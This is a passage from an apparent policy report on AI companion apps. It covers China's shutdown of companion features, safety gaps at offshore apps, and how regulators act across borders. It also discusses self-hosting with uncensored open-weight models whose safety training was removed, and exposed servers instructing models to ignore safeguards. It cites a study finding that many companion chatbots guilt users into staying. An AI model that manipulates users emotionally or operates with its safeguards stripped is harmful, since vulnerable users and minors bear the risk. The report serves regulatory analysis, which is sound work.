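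People who tried to stop depending on companies ran into practical limits. Some connected their own chat program to a model that a company runs. This gave them control of the records but not of the model, and one commenter warned that the company could still cut off access. Running the model locally removes that risk, but one user who did so missed the companion's unprompted messages and found it hard to recreate the old warmth. In another discussion, a person who was advised to rebuild their companion locally replied that they had no computer. Another user suggested that they save the records for now and try later.

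Volunteers filled some of these gaps by sharing export tools and tutorials, and sometimes by sorting a stranger's chat history. Whether a user could rebuild a companion therefore depended partly on finding people who could help. Some users called others traitors for moving to Maoxiang, while others defended those who moved.

The study can't show how common any of this was, because it covers only people who wrote about their loss. Of the 34 posts sampled from after the shutdown, 14 had disappeared, so the evidence is weakest on where users eventually settled. The search terms named Maoxiang and Xingye but no foreign app, and the screening instructions treated posts about foreign services as irrelevant unless the writer linked them to the shutdown. Both choices suit a study of Chinese regulation, but they may make domestic destinations look more important than they were. Users may also have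 been reluctant to discuss VPNs on a Chinese platform.

### How much this reveals about flight offshore

Most of the documented movement was between services in China, and some was between ByteDance's own apps. A user who switched from Doubao to Maoxiang was still on a service the rules cover, and Maoxiang can stay open to adults without breaking them.

Chinese users had good reasons not to switch to foreign apps or self-hosted tools. 钛媒体 notes that GPT and Gemini require special internet access from China, and that SillyTavern, a program for people who want to set up their own characters, is hard to configure. Doubao had been free, took voice calls and could understand photos. For an American, a foreign companion app may be as easy to install as a domestic one, so the Chinese experience probably understates how many Americans would go offshore after a comparable shutdown. However, the new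 American laws mostly require less than a shutdown, which would give fewer people a reason to leave.

Users can end up worse off even when they move to an app under the same law. The Measures aim to reduce dependence, but the first large shutdown they prompted sent users from a free feature of Doubao to Maoxiang, which makes money from users' attachment. In August, Maoxiang earned about four times as much per monthly user from iPhone purchases as Xingye did. Three long-standing users told the DT Business Observer how small payments had added up. One had spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months, and another talked to her characters for up to ten hours on days off. A creator on the app told 钛媒体 that sexually suggestive characters attracted more interaction despite the filters, and that the recommendation system then promoted them further.

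Some Chinese suppliers were selling companion apps abroad well before the Measures. An executive at a large technology company told the Economic Observer that the only sensible strategy was to sell plain tools in China and companionship overseas. Small teams in Guangzhou release several near-identical apps to see which one becomes popular, often with content that China doesn't allow. Stricter rules at home make this trade more attractive, so users elsewhere may find more Chinese-made apps even if few Chinese users leave for foreign ones.

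### Grief and relief

Some users grieved over the closures. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, and she told the Associated Press that she cried for days. Ruirui, a secondary school student whom the Economic Observer interviewed, has a leg condition, and classmates had insulted her over it. Her one basic instruction to her companion was never to look down on her. When she mentioned her leg, it described the two of them travelling abroad and watching a sunset, instead of repeatedly telling her to go to hospital as other people might. This comforted her, but it also shows why a regulator might worry about a companion that always soothes its user.

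A woman surnamed Chen modelled her companion on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that it had let her say things she had bottled up, but that chatting with it became an addiction and made her cling to the past. After the shutdown she joined a campaign group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another version on a different platform. The replacements didn't feel the same, and she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the original back. She did have the dependence that the rule was meant to prevent, but the abrupt closure led her to look for substitutes.

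Just Security reported that some parents whose young children used companions heavily were relieved. The technology executive said some apps targeted girls of about 14 in small cities, who spent two or three hours at a time on them and paid readily. None of the studies followed these children, so it is unknown whether they stopped using companions or found another app.

Many users who lost their companions were open to some regulation. One RedNote commenter would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable fee if existing relationships could continue, and others wanted stronger protection for minors and more choice for adults.

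### Action against the smaller apps

Regulators were putting pressure on smaller companion apps before the Measures took effect. In late May, reports accused EchoMe, Zhumengdao and a third app of using sexual innuendo, charging to unlock intimate scenes and letting users skip the mode for minors with one tap. On 26 June the Shanghai internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules. Ma and Zhang name MiniMax among the companies removing them. The total covers agents of every kind, including some that promoted sports gambling, so it doesn't show how many were companions.

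The apps then tightened their controls to different degrees. In mid-July, Zhumengdao announced better protection for minors, clearer AI labels and a better complaints process. Maoxiang's mode for minors left only four agents, all teachers or tutors. But in Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the company said only that it "may" require age verification. A child could also avoid the restrictions by registering with an adult's phone or identity number.

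The authorities can summon a company's legal representative, fine the company or suspend its service. App stores must check an app's safety filing before listing the app. Neither Just Security nor Yuan and colleagues report a fine or suspension of a smaller companion app under the Measures, but both wrote within a few months of the start date.

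## Offshore companion apps, the protections they lack and how regulators can reach them

Shanghai's internet regulator could get thousands of agents removed because the companies that hosted them are in China. Regulators elsewhere often face companion apps run from another country, most likely the United States. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 110 companion platforms. According to ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, which draws on the same survey, 52% of the companies have their headquarters in the United States and 10% in China. Replika and Character.AI, for example, are offshore services to an Italian or Australian regulator. Offshore apps that belong to large companies with lawyers call for a different kind of enforcement than apps run by one person.

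### Who runs the apps and how they earn money

App stores carry almost 500 companion apps, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, and many more services exist only as websites. ChinaTalk estimates that dating-themed chatbots have about 29 million monthly users, not counting platforms such as Character.AI, which also offer romantic characters.

In *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four people who had built small companion or roleplay platforms. Noé Campo built one in Paris in three weeks, and within a few months it had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. Minh Luong ran another alone from London until he sold it, and says it now has 100,000 users. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife run a roleplay app from Romania and read all the content it flags.

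These developers recruit people who are unhappy with larger services. Dennis Colley, who launched a site in Canada in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI, and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Luong found his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and many came from Character.AI communities. These accounts are some of the only evidence of where Character.AI's users went, but they come from developers describing their own success. Luong's platform didn't collect ages, so nobody knows how many of the newcomers were teenagers. Even 100,000 users is small compared with Character.AI's millions.

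A small team can compete because it doesn't have to train a model. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), by the security company Oversecured, describes many companion apps as wrappers, in which the developer adds a personality, a screen and a payment system to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to an open one. Luong let users connect models of their choice, including some without safety training. Chub AI told the Australian regulator that it used only models that hobbyists had retrained and shared, and that it had further adjusted just over half of them.

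These apps make most of their money from subscriptions and in-app purchases. Campo allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. Linky AI, one of the larger apps, took in about $700,000 through the app stores in one month, according to an outside estimate that Indicator cites.

A data leak exposed the finances of another developer, Imagime Interactive in Hong Kong. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that its two apps had over 400,000 users and had probably earned more than $1 million. The average user had spent only a few dollars, but some had spent as much as $18,000. If revenue was close to $1 million, one such customer brought in as much as about 7,000 average users, which gives the developer a strong reason to keep its most attached users from losing interest.

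### How they compare with the large services

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* provides the most detailed comparison. It covers July to September 2025 and relies on the companies' own answers, which eSafety didn't test.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, of 7 employees | None dedicated |
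| Models with checks for self-harm in users' messages | All | About half of the relevant ones, plus one that a partner checks | Half | None |
| Models with checks for new child sexual abuse material in their output | All relevant ones | About two-thirds of the relevant ones | Half | None |
| Response to users it found to be under its minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
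| Trained models on users' conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later change in Australia | Age checks; no open-ended chat for under-18s | Subscribers only | Promised further age checks | Blocked the country |

All four companies are based outside Australia, so being offshore can't explain the gap between Character.AI and Chub AI. Size and public pressure are better explanations, since Character.AI had more staff and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users.

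Age checks were poor at all four companies in 2025. Many romantic apps also have app-store ratings that allow children to use them. PPC Land's *DeepSee buyers lose age ratings on 60 of 4,346 AI companion apps* lists two that are rated suitable for everyone and have a million downloads each. Character.AI and Talkie, with 50 million downloads each, are rated for teenagers.

Since then Character.AI has adopted stronger age checks than many of the small platforms that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed, which still only ask users to tick a box. Fancsiki raised his app's minimum age from 13 to 16 but said that stronger checks would drive users away. Adult sites lost traffic in Britain, which suggests he is right.

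The small services also respond worse to suicidal users. Chub AI didn't check conversations for self-harm. Character.AI referred people to help when their messages matched a list of terms, though such a list misses anyone who describes their distress in other words. It's unclear whether Chai directed users to support. eSafety counts it among the companies that didn't, but Chai said it passed messages about self-harm to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation".

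Some small platforms host harmful characters as well as failing to help. The Bureau's reporters found a popular character presented as looking for a "perfect suicide partner". But the deaths that led to the American laws involved Character.AI and ChatGPT. Large services have so many users that they could account for most of the known deaths even if each user were safer there, so we can't rank the apps' safety by counting deaths.

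The large services have better tools against illegal sexual content but don't always use them well. Chub AI checked no output and instead chose models it thought were less likely to produce adult material. Nomi suspended people for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material, a penalty eSafety considers inadequate. Character.AI checked everything and acted against users when this material appeared in its models' output. But when it found requests for new material of this kind, it didn't ban or suspend the users, or report the requests to the American centre that collects such reports.

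User reports are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports about child sexual abuse material in the three months, and Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI has far more users, and Nomi doesn't let users share characters, so fewer people can notice a problem there. Very large companies have failed here too. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over intimate images that its Grok chatbot allegedly generated, according to Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms*, and X has since restricted the feature.

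### Leaked conversations and pressure to spend

The leak at Imagime shows what users risk on a badly run service. For about two weeks in 2025, anyone with the right link could view more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos. The data contained no names or email addresses, but it included IP addresses and device identifiers, which a blackmailer could match with other leaks. A breach at MyLovely.AI in April 2026 was smaller but more dangerous for each user affected. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that it exposed the email addresses of the service's 106,362 users and nearly 70,000 explicit requests tied to individual accounts.

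Such weaknesses are common. SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026) reports on Oversecured's audit of 17 companion apps with over 150 million users combined. The audit found a possible route to stored conversations in ten apps, and flaws in six that could give direct access. Oversecured sells security scans, so it gains from alarming results, and it looked for weaknesses rather than actual thefts. But it plausibly explains that the developer of a wrapper app handles logins and storage, so using a careful company's model does not protect the conversations. One developer had left the keys to its OpenAI and Google Cloud accounts in the app's code, where anyone who took the app apart could find them.

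A bigger company isn't necessarily safer. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a popular general chatbot app exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of whom had asked about suicide. The cause was a misconfigured database, an error as basic as Imagime's.

Another risk of using a tiny service is that the owner may read users' conversations. Campo's site told people that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but he could open every conversation and every photo, about a third of which his system had labelled "intimate". He admitted to the Bureau that he needed to encrypt everything. Luong had read many of his users' chats and found some of them disturbing.

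The difference is smaller for pressure to spend. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited the five most popular apps that focus on relationships with customisable characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each app, from opening an account to buying a subscription and cancelling it, and recorded what the app sent after 4 and 25 hours of silence. Others then marked every dark pattern (a design that benefits the company at the user's expense).

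All five apps had many of them. The researchers counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information alone. Linky had slot machine games, and HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat. The study didn't include small apps for comparison, but it shows that choosing a popular app doesn't protect users from these practices.

The large apps also make it hard to leave a conversation. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on six of the most downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai. The Bureau reports that 37.4% of the chatbots' replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt. Campo's system similarly emails users who have been silent for several days, with a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Colley, by contrast, gives users unlimited free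 messages, which is more generous than several of the big apps.

A user who moves from a large service to a small one therefore loses the most protection in age checks, crisis support and the filtering of illegal content. The evidence doesn't show that small services put users under more pressure to spend. The owner of a small service may pose a greater risk to users' conversations, but large apps have had larger leaks.

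### Fines and orders across borders

The longest case against a foreign companion company is Italy's against Luka, the American owner of Replika. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to suspend service in Italy in February 2023, citing risks to children. Luka then added age checks and made other corrections, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. In 2025 the authority fined Luka and opened a second investigation, into how the company had trained its model.

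The order only partly changed the company's behaviour. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, technical tests found Replika's age checks still deficient in several respects. The order may also have had a large side effect on adults in other countries, who lost erotic roleplay when Replika removed it in the same month. The authority's case was about children and personal data, and the timing doesn't prove that the order caused the removal. But a company with one product worldwide may well respond to one country's order by changing the app for everyone.

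Ofcom's case against AVS Group, which runs 18 adult websites, shows that a fine can lead a company to comply before it pays. AVS put age checks on all 18 sites after Ofcom's decision, although it missed the deadline for paying its penalties. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* says the regulator was considering how to recover the money. Delay would have cost AVS more, because Ofcom had added daily penalties that would accumulate until the company complied or reached a limit of 60 or 100 days.

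In January 2026 Ofcom also began investigating a companion service, Novi Ltd's Joi.com. It is examining whether Novi failed to keep children away from pornography on the site, and whether it ever assessed if children were likely to use it (Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026)). The case was still open in June. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts Novi's audience at nearly 6.5 million people a month, of whom 100,000 to 300,000 were in Britain. That is between 1.5% and 5% of its users, so Novi could decide that leaving the country costs less than checking ages.

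Fines are better suited to companies of that size than to Campo's site, where a single case would cost the regulator far more than the business earns. Even finding someone to hold responsible can be difficult. The *Policy Brief on AI Companions* from the AI Accountability Lab, which audited the five apps, reports that several apps' terms apply the law of a country outside Britain and the EU and don't name the legally required local representative.

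### Blocks by the services themselves

Companies under investigation sometimes block a whole country instead of complying. Chub AI began by blocking explicit characters for Australians in July 2025, and people who searched for some of them saw a notice that ended "Please use a VPN". It blocked the entire country on 1 October, two weeks before eSafety sent its formal notices but after the regulator had begun to press companies about protecting children.

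eSafety counts the withdrawal as a positive development. It does protect anyone who doesn't look for a way around it, and 0.4% of Australian children had used Chub AI, or roughly 10,000 if the survey is accurate. (In a sample of 1,950, that is about eight children.) But an Australian who had stayed on the restricted version would have had no explicit characters. One who uses a VPN gets the full version, so the people who evade the block may end up with less protection than they had in August.

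A company can also end an investigation by blocking users in the regulator's country. Ofcom opened a case against Duplanto Ltd over an adult site in July 2025 and closed it without any findings once the company had restricted British visitors. In *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance*, Ofcom warns that it may return to the case if the restriction is removed. This outcome takes the regulator little effort, but adults lose access along with children, and the site doesn't change for users elsewhere. The American adult-site data suggest that a good deal of use continues through VPNs after such blocks.

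### App stores, payments and suppliers

App stores give regulators fewer companies to deal with, all with local offices and reputations to protect. After the Imagime leak, one of its apps, Chattee Chat, disappeared from Google Play. By the time heise online published *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*, both Imagime apps were also missing from Apple's store. An app missing from the stores will struggle to attract new users. But the developer told Android users to install Chattee from outside the store, where Google no longer reviews what the developer distributes.

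China requires app stores to check a companion app's safety filing, and stores can suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. This gives officials leverage over small developers, who need the stores more than ByteDance does. A service must assess its own safety when it launches, when it changes significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. But Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so an app could pass without anyone examining the main risk the law is meant to reduce.

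Apple announced in February 2026 that it would check the ages of people in Australia who download apps rated 18 and over. The checks could help with apps openly labelled as adult, which 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 have used as companions. They won't help with romantic apps that have a lower rating, so regulators who rely on app stores also need to check the ratings. Neither the Australian nor the Chinese approach covers companions that run on ordinary websites.

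Payment companies could put pressure on the websites that charge, as they can on casinos, but none of the regulators in these cases acted through them. A ban on card payments could push paid services towards cryptocurrency, or towards advertising, which rewards them for keeping people online longer. Chai uses payments in a milder way, by now requiring Australians to subscribe before they can chat. This probably keeps out many children who have no card, but it doesn't establish anyone's age, and it ties Chai's income more closely to users' attachment.

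Regulators could also press the companies that supply the models. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosts one of its models and already blocks harmful requests. However, the partner checks only what users type, not what the model produces.

The reach of this pressure depends on which models an app uses. Two-thirds of Nomi's models were standard commercial models from another company, so a supplier's terms might affect it a great deal. Chub AI's models came from hobbyists, and no supplier could withdraw them by closing an account. If OpenAI and Google cut off every small companion developer, some would close. Others would probably switch to the kind of model Chub AI uses and lose whatever safeguards the commercial models had.

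Some users don't need a developer because they can build their own chatbots. Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots for the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that people are forming communities to teach one another how to build them without any safeguards.

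## Running companion models at home

When someone builds their own chatbot, the regulator has no company to fine and no app to remove from a store. The builder also has to find the hardware and do work that a companion app normally does. Nobody has measured how many people are willing to do this, so any forecast must be based on what self-hosting involves and whom it suits.

### The parts of a self-hosted companion

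An open-weight model writes the companion's replies, and a program such as Ollama or llama.cpp runs the model. The user types into a chat interface. SillyTavern, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2023, is a popular one for roleplay. Its users describe the companion in a character card, a set of instructions that the interface passes to the model. The setup also needs a memory store, because the model itself retains nothing from one message to the next.

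Each time Dale wrote to Wren, SillyTavern would send the model Wren's description, the recent conversation and any stored notes that seemed relevant. He could write a note about the ship's home port for the program to add whenever the port came up, or have it summarise old chats. How well Wren appeared to remember him would depend a good deal on how well he kept the notes. Some people already do this with ordinary chatbots. Lee and colleagues found that their interviewees kept records of the relationship in Google Docs or the note-taking program Obsidian, and had to prune them as they went out of date. Those files contain much of what a person needs to rebuild a companion at home.

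SillyTavern is an interface that runs on the user's computer and can connect to a model on the same machine or to one that a company hosts. The two look much the same on screen, but a hosted model sends every message to the company, while in a fully local setup the conversation never has to leave the user's home. *Silent Brothers*, by security researchers at SentinelLABS, explains that a company hosting a model can watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of a downloaded model mostly can't do either. A survey that asked only whether people used SillyTavern would therefore not separate users whose chats no company can see from users whose accounts a company can close.

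A self-hoster who rents a machine controls the software, but the cloud company can still switch the machine off.

### The supply of uncensored models

A self-hosted model isn't necessarily uncensored. Large developers usually train their open-weight models to refuse some requests, and downloaded copies still refuse them unless someone alters the model.

The fullest count of uncensored models comes from Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for terms in English, Chinese and Japanese that suggest a model is uncensored. They also checked everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (project pages and their files) dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as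 false matches.

That left 12,360 repositories linked to removing models' safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies. The rest were either blends of several models or datasets for making more altered models. A similar search of GitHub, where programmers share code, found 1,643 projects that used or recommended an uncensored model.

No person checked GPT-5's decisions against a reference sample, so the error rate is unknown. The search also left out other hosts, such as China's ModelScope. The totals are good evidence that supply is plentiful, but a difference of a few hundred wouldn't mean much.

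Most of the repositories are compressed copies because compression makes a model usable at home. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, it takes up about 4GB and fits on an ordinary gaming card, but loses some quality. Uploaders therefore repackage popular models in several formats for different programs and computers.

Those copies make removal difficult. Originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, mostly on other people's accounts, and removing the original doesn't remove them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier study by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), found that a third of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to other leading platforms. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues report that downstream copies persist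 but don't say how many. Hosts also can't delete files that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

The supply of uncensored models is also growing. A tool released in late 2025 automated the alteration that produces them, and the output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

### Why repositories and downloads are not users

Twelve thousand repositories could serve a few thousand hobbyists or several million people. Download counts are a poor guide to which, because Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that automated tests and bots inflate the numbers, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used better records and counted at most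 one download per user per day. Even then, old models showed heavy traffic from software that fetched them automatically and hardly used them.

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models and reported that one had over 19 million downloads. That model, Mistral 7B, is an ordinary base model that the French company Mistral released without built-in moderation. People downloaded it for every purpose that a small language model can serve, so the figure is almost no help in estimating companion use.

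GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects, are no better for counting users, but they show which projects attract interest. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total. The 92 built for erotic roleplay or stories averaged fewer than four each. SillyTavern alone had 30,400 in July 2026, according to DEV.co. A general interface will run nearly any model, so people who want roleplay don't need a project made for uncensored models, and the 92 projects probably represent a small part of the activity.

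Researchers can also scan the internet for home servers. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and its partner Censys found 175,108 machines running Ollama that outsiders could reach. The scan missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, which accepts connections only from the same machine. A person chatting at home would normally keep that default. SentinelLABS counted at least 201 machines with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards.

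None of these sources supports an estimate of how many people run a companion at home. The most direct clue comes from Lee and colleagues' interviews, in which one of the six people who moved a companion from ChatGPT chose a local model, but those six were unusually committed.

### Money, skill and quality

The main expense is a graphics card, whose memory limits the size of the model it can run well. SillyTavern's developers recommend an Nvidia card with at least 6GB for running models locally. Many gaming computers already have one, so their owners can start without buying hardware. Everyone else needs to buy a card, and a worldwide shortage of memory chips has raised prices sharply.

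Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) lists median American prices for new cards. The table's rows for the phone and the largest card show versions of Gemma 4, Google's current open-weight family, and use memory figures from the unsigned blog Intelligibberish (2026). The middle two rows are estimates that assume 4-bit compression and leave memory for the conversation.

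| Hardware | Price, August 2026 | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | Already owned | Gemma 4 E2B, in about 1.5GB |
| RTX 5050, 8GB | $315 | About 8 billion parameters |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16GB | $805 | About 20 billion parameters |
| RTX 5090, 32GB | $4,700 | Gemma 4 31B, in about 20GB |

The 16GB card is the natural choice for a serious hobbyist. Its median price is $805, about double the $400 that shoppers could find it for in November 2025 (PC Gamer, 2026), although $400 was a good deal at the time. The RTX 5090 passed $5,000 around the start of September (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). By the fourth quarter, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the increase across graphics cards at 35% in three months.

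A hosted model is far cheaper to start with. Garcia and colleagues report that Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models among others, charges 50 cents per million tokens (word fragments) sent to its roleplay model. If each message carries 8,000 tokens of description and history, 100 messages a day would cost about $12 a month, plus a charge for the replies. At $12 a month, it would take more than five years to spend the price of the 16GB card. Cost alone should therefore lead many people who install a local interface to connect it to a company's model, and regulators can still contact that company.

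Running a companion at home also excludes people without the technical skill. SillyTavern's introduction mentions a "steep learning curve" and describes it as part of the fun. A newcomer has to install supporting software, choose a model that fits on their graphics card and adjust how it writes. Ollama can download and start a model with a single command, and a general AI assistant can guide a beginner through the rest. But someone grieving for a companion may not want to spend an evening working through error messages. At least one Chinese user who was advised to rebuild a companion locally had no computer.

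Self-hosting works worst on phones. The smallest Gemma 4 models can run on a phone, but they write less well than the large models behind the main apps. An Android owner can install SillyTavern through a command-line program, which few casual users would attempt. A phone can also connect to a model on a home computer, though a mistake in the setup can expose the conversations to strangers.

For someone with a good graphics card, quality is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data include scores from Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1,343, and Gemma 3 27B, a model small enough for one card, scored 1,363 in March 2025. On that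 measure, a home user could already run a better chatbot than an early version of GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users campaigned to keep.

But votes on short exchanges don't test whether a character stays consistent for a year. The campaigners also wanted GPT-4o's particular manner, which no open model reproduces exactly. Epoch AI adds that developers of small models may tune them to do well on benchmarks, so the real gap could be wider. The largest open models come closer to the leaders, but most are too big for a home computer. Epoch AI puts the largest models' average lag since January 2026 at four months, while *How far behind are open models?* finds 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions aren't public.

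The gap between models that run at home and much larger ones may keep narrowing. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a very large open model, in about 18 months. This is an enthusiast's forecast, but the trend is well established. The barriers fall with every new model for people who already own a suitable graphics card, but they have risen over the past year for people who would have to buy one.

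Dale could have a passable version of Wren running in a weekend if he has a gaming computer and likes tinkering. With only a phone, he is much more likely to install another app. Self-hosting is realistic for a technically confident minority, many of whom may already do it for other purposes, and for people so attached to a companion that they will learn how. A rule that affected millions of casual users would probably lead few of them to self-host.

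### What the user gains and gives up

A fully local companion protects the user from some of the worst failures of commercial apps. Developers can't read the conversations or leak them from a company database. The model file changes only if the user changes it, so a company can't retire the companion or alter its character overnight. Nobody earns money from the user's attachment or has a reason to send messages designed to bring them back.

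Running a companion at home keeps conversations private only if the system is set up correctly. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers open to the internet, and 117 of them let anyone read what people had typed. A companion can stay the same once it runs at home, but moving it there may change it. Several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees doubted that a companion would survive a transfer intact, and one said he "had to accept that he [the companion] would be a little bit different".

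People who run a companion model at home lose every protection that depends on a company. Nobody checks their age, notices a change in mood over several weeks or interrupts a ten-hour session. An unaltered open model may still suggest a crisis line when someone mentions suicide, because its developer trained it to, but nobody monitors whether it does so reliably. Uncensored models are riskier. Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

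Users could add their own safeguards. *CompanionSafe* (2026), one attempt to develop guardrails for companion chatbots, covers risks that emerge over several messages. But local users would have to install such a filter themselves, and they could turn it off when they are distressed, which is when it would matter most.

How much protection users lose also depends on which app they leave. Someone who moves from Character.AI to an uncensored model gives up age checks and crisis referrals. But Chub AI had no self-harm checks, so a user who leaves an app like it for an unaltered model from Google may lose nothing, and gains privacy. Some users wouldn't want an uncensored model. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed refused to push a companion past its limits because it felt "like trying to hack it".

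If a self-hosted companion contributes to a death, the family has no operator to sue. They might try to sue the model's developer or whoever altered it, but 61% of the people who made uncensored models published only one, and many would be hard to find.

### What people use these models for

UpGuard's study is one of the few to look directly at what people typed. Of the 117 servers UpGuard could read, 94 showed a stock test question or nothing. The longest prompts by far came from three chatbots running elaborate erotic roleplay. UpGuard watched two of them for 24 hours and counted 952 messages in 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved sexual content about fictional children.

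Two misconfigured servers are too small a sample to estimate a rate for home users in general, but they show that the problem exists and that nobody was filtering the output. The large number of scenarios in one day suggests that several people were sharing the servers. If so, whoever ran them was providing a service to others and was not just a private user.

Other evidence comes from places where misuse would be expected. Lin and colleagues read 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where the main uses were erotic roleplay, writing malicious code and hacking. GPT-5 classed 25% of the GitHub projects as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, was general chatbots, which people could use for anything from crime to fiction that a mainstream model refuses to write.

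None of these studies recorded anyone's age. A 15-year-old with a gaming computer can download a model without buying anything or proving who they are. Older teenagers seem the most likely minors to do this, and the British and American browsing panels missed them too. Researchers could fill this gap by surveying minors about companion use and asking whether they run a model themselves.

### What the law can reach

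The American companion laws probably don't reach a person who runs a companion only for themselves, but they may apply once other people can use it. Garcia and colleagues found 110 projects that connect uncensored models to the messaging app Telegram, where people with no technical skill can talk to them. The owner of such a bot could count as an operator under New York's law, however few users it has, although the attorney general would first have to find the owner. SentinelLABS couldn't identify the type of network behind 16% to 19% of the machines it scanned.

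These laws are less clear about people who supply the parts of a self-hosted companion. SillyTavern comes with a ready-made character, so a broad reading of "making available" a companion might cover the volunteers who write the program. They charge nothing and can't see who uses it, so they would have no practical way to check ages or respond to a crisis. A legislature that doesn't intend this result should exclude people who publish software or models without running a service.

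Hosts such as Hugging Face are easier to regulate because they are companies with a public site. In a July letter, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) quoted Hugging Face's bans on sexual content involving minors and on sexual content made without consent, and questioned how well the company enforces them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of image tools that run on the site, found that only 3% showed any sign of checking what they produced. Of the requests the auditors monitored, 73% were sexual and 6.7% targeted a minor. The European Commission said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

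Australia has gone furthest in setting duties for model hosts. It treats a "model distribution platform" as a separate category, and eSafety (2026) lists the obligations that may apply, including enforcing policies against the worst illegal material, handling users' reports and having systems to deter misuse. After eSafety raised concerns in 2025, Hugging Face changed its terms worldwide to require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models will produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A separate Australian code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), sets specific measures for these platforms on pornography and self-harm material.

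The EU has added a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them, as AI Forensics explains. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen.

These rules deal mainly with illegal content, so a host could obey all of them and still distribute a model that plays a devoted partner for 12 hours a day. Text also receives less attention than images. A British child protection charity has called for new laws against chatbots that simulate sexual communication with a child, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

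Lawmakers could instead put duties on the developers who release open models. There are few of them, and SentinelLABS found that most exposed machines relied on the same handful of model families. A developer can test a model before release and make its safety training harder to remove, but can't recall it afterwards. Licences offer some leverage, since Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the uncensored models behind commercial and other web applications were being used in breach of their licences, but enforcing one against an anonymous hobbyist would be harder. National rules would also miss much of the supply, because Chinese models account for 38% of the uncensored repositories, and Alibaba's Qwen family for most of those.

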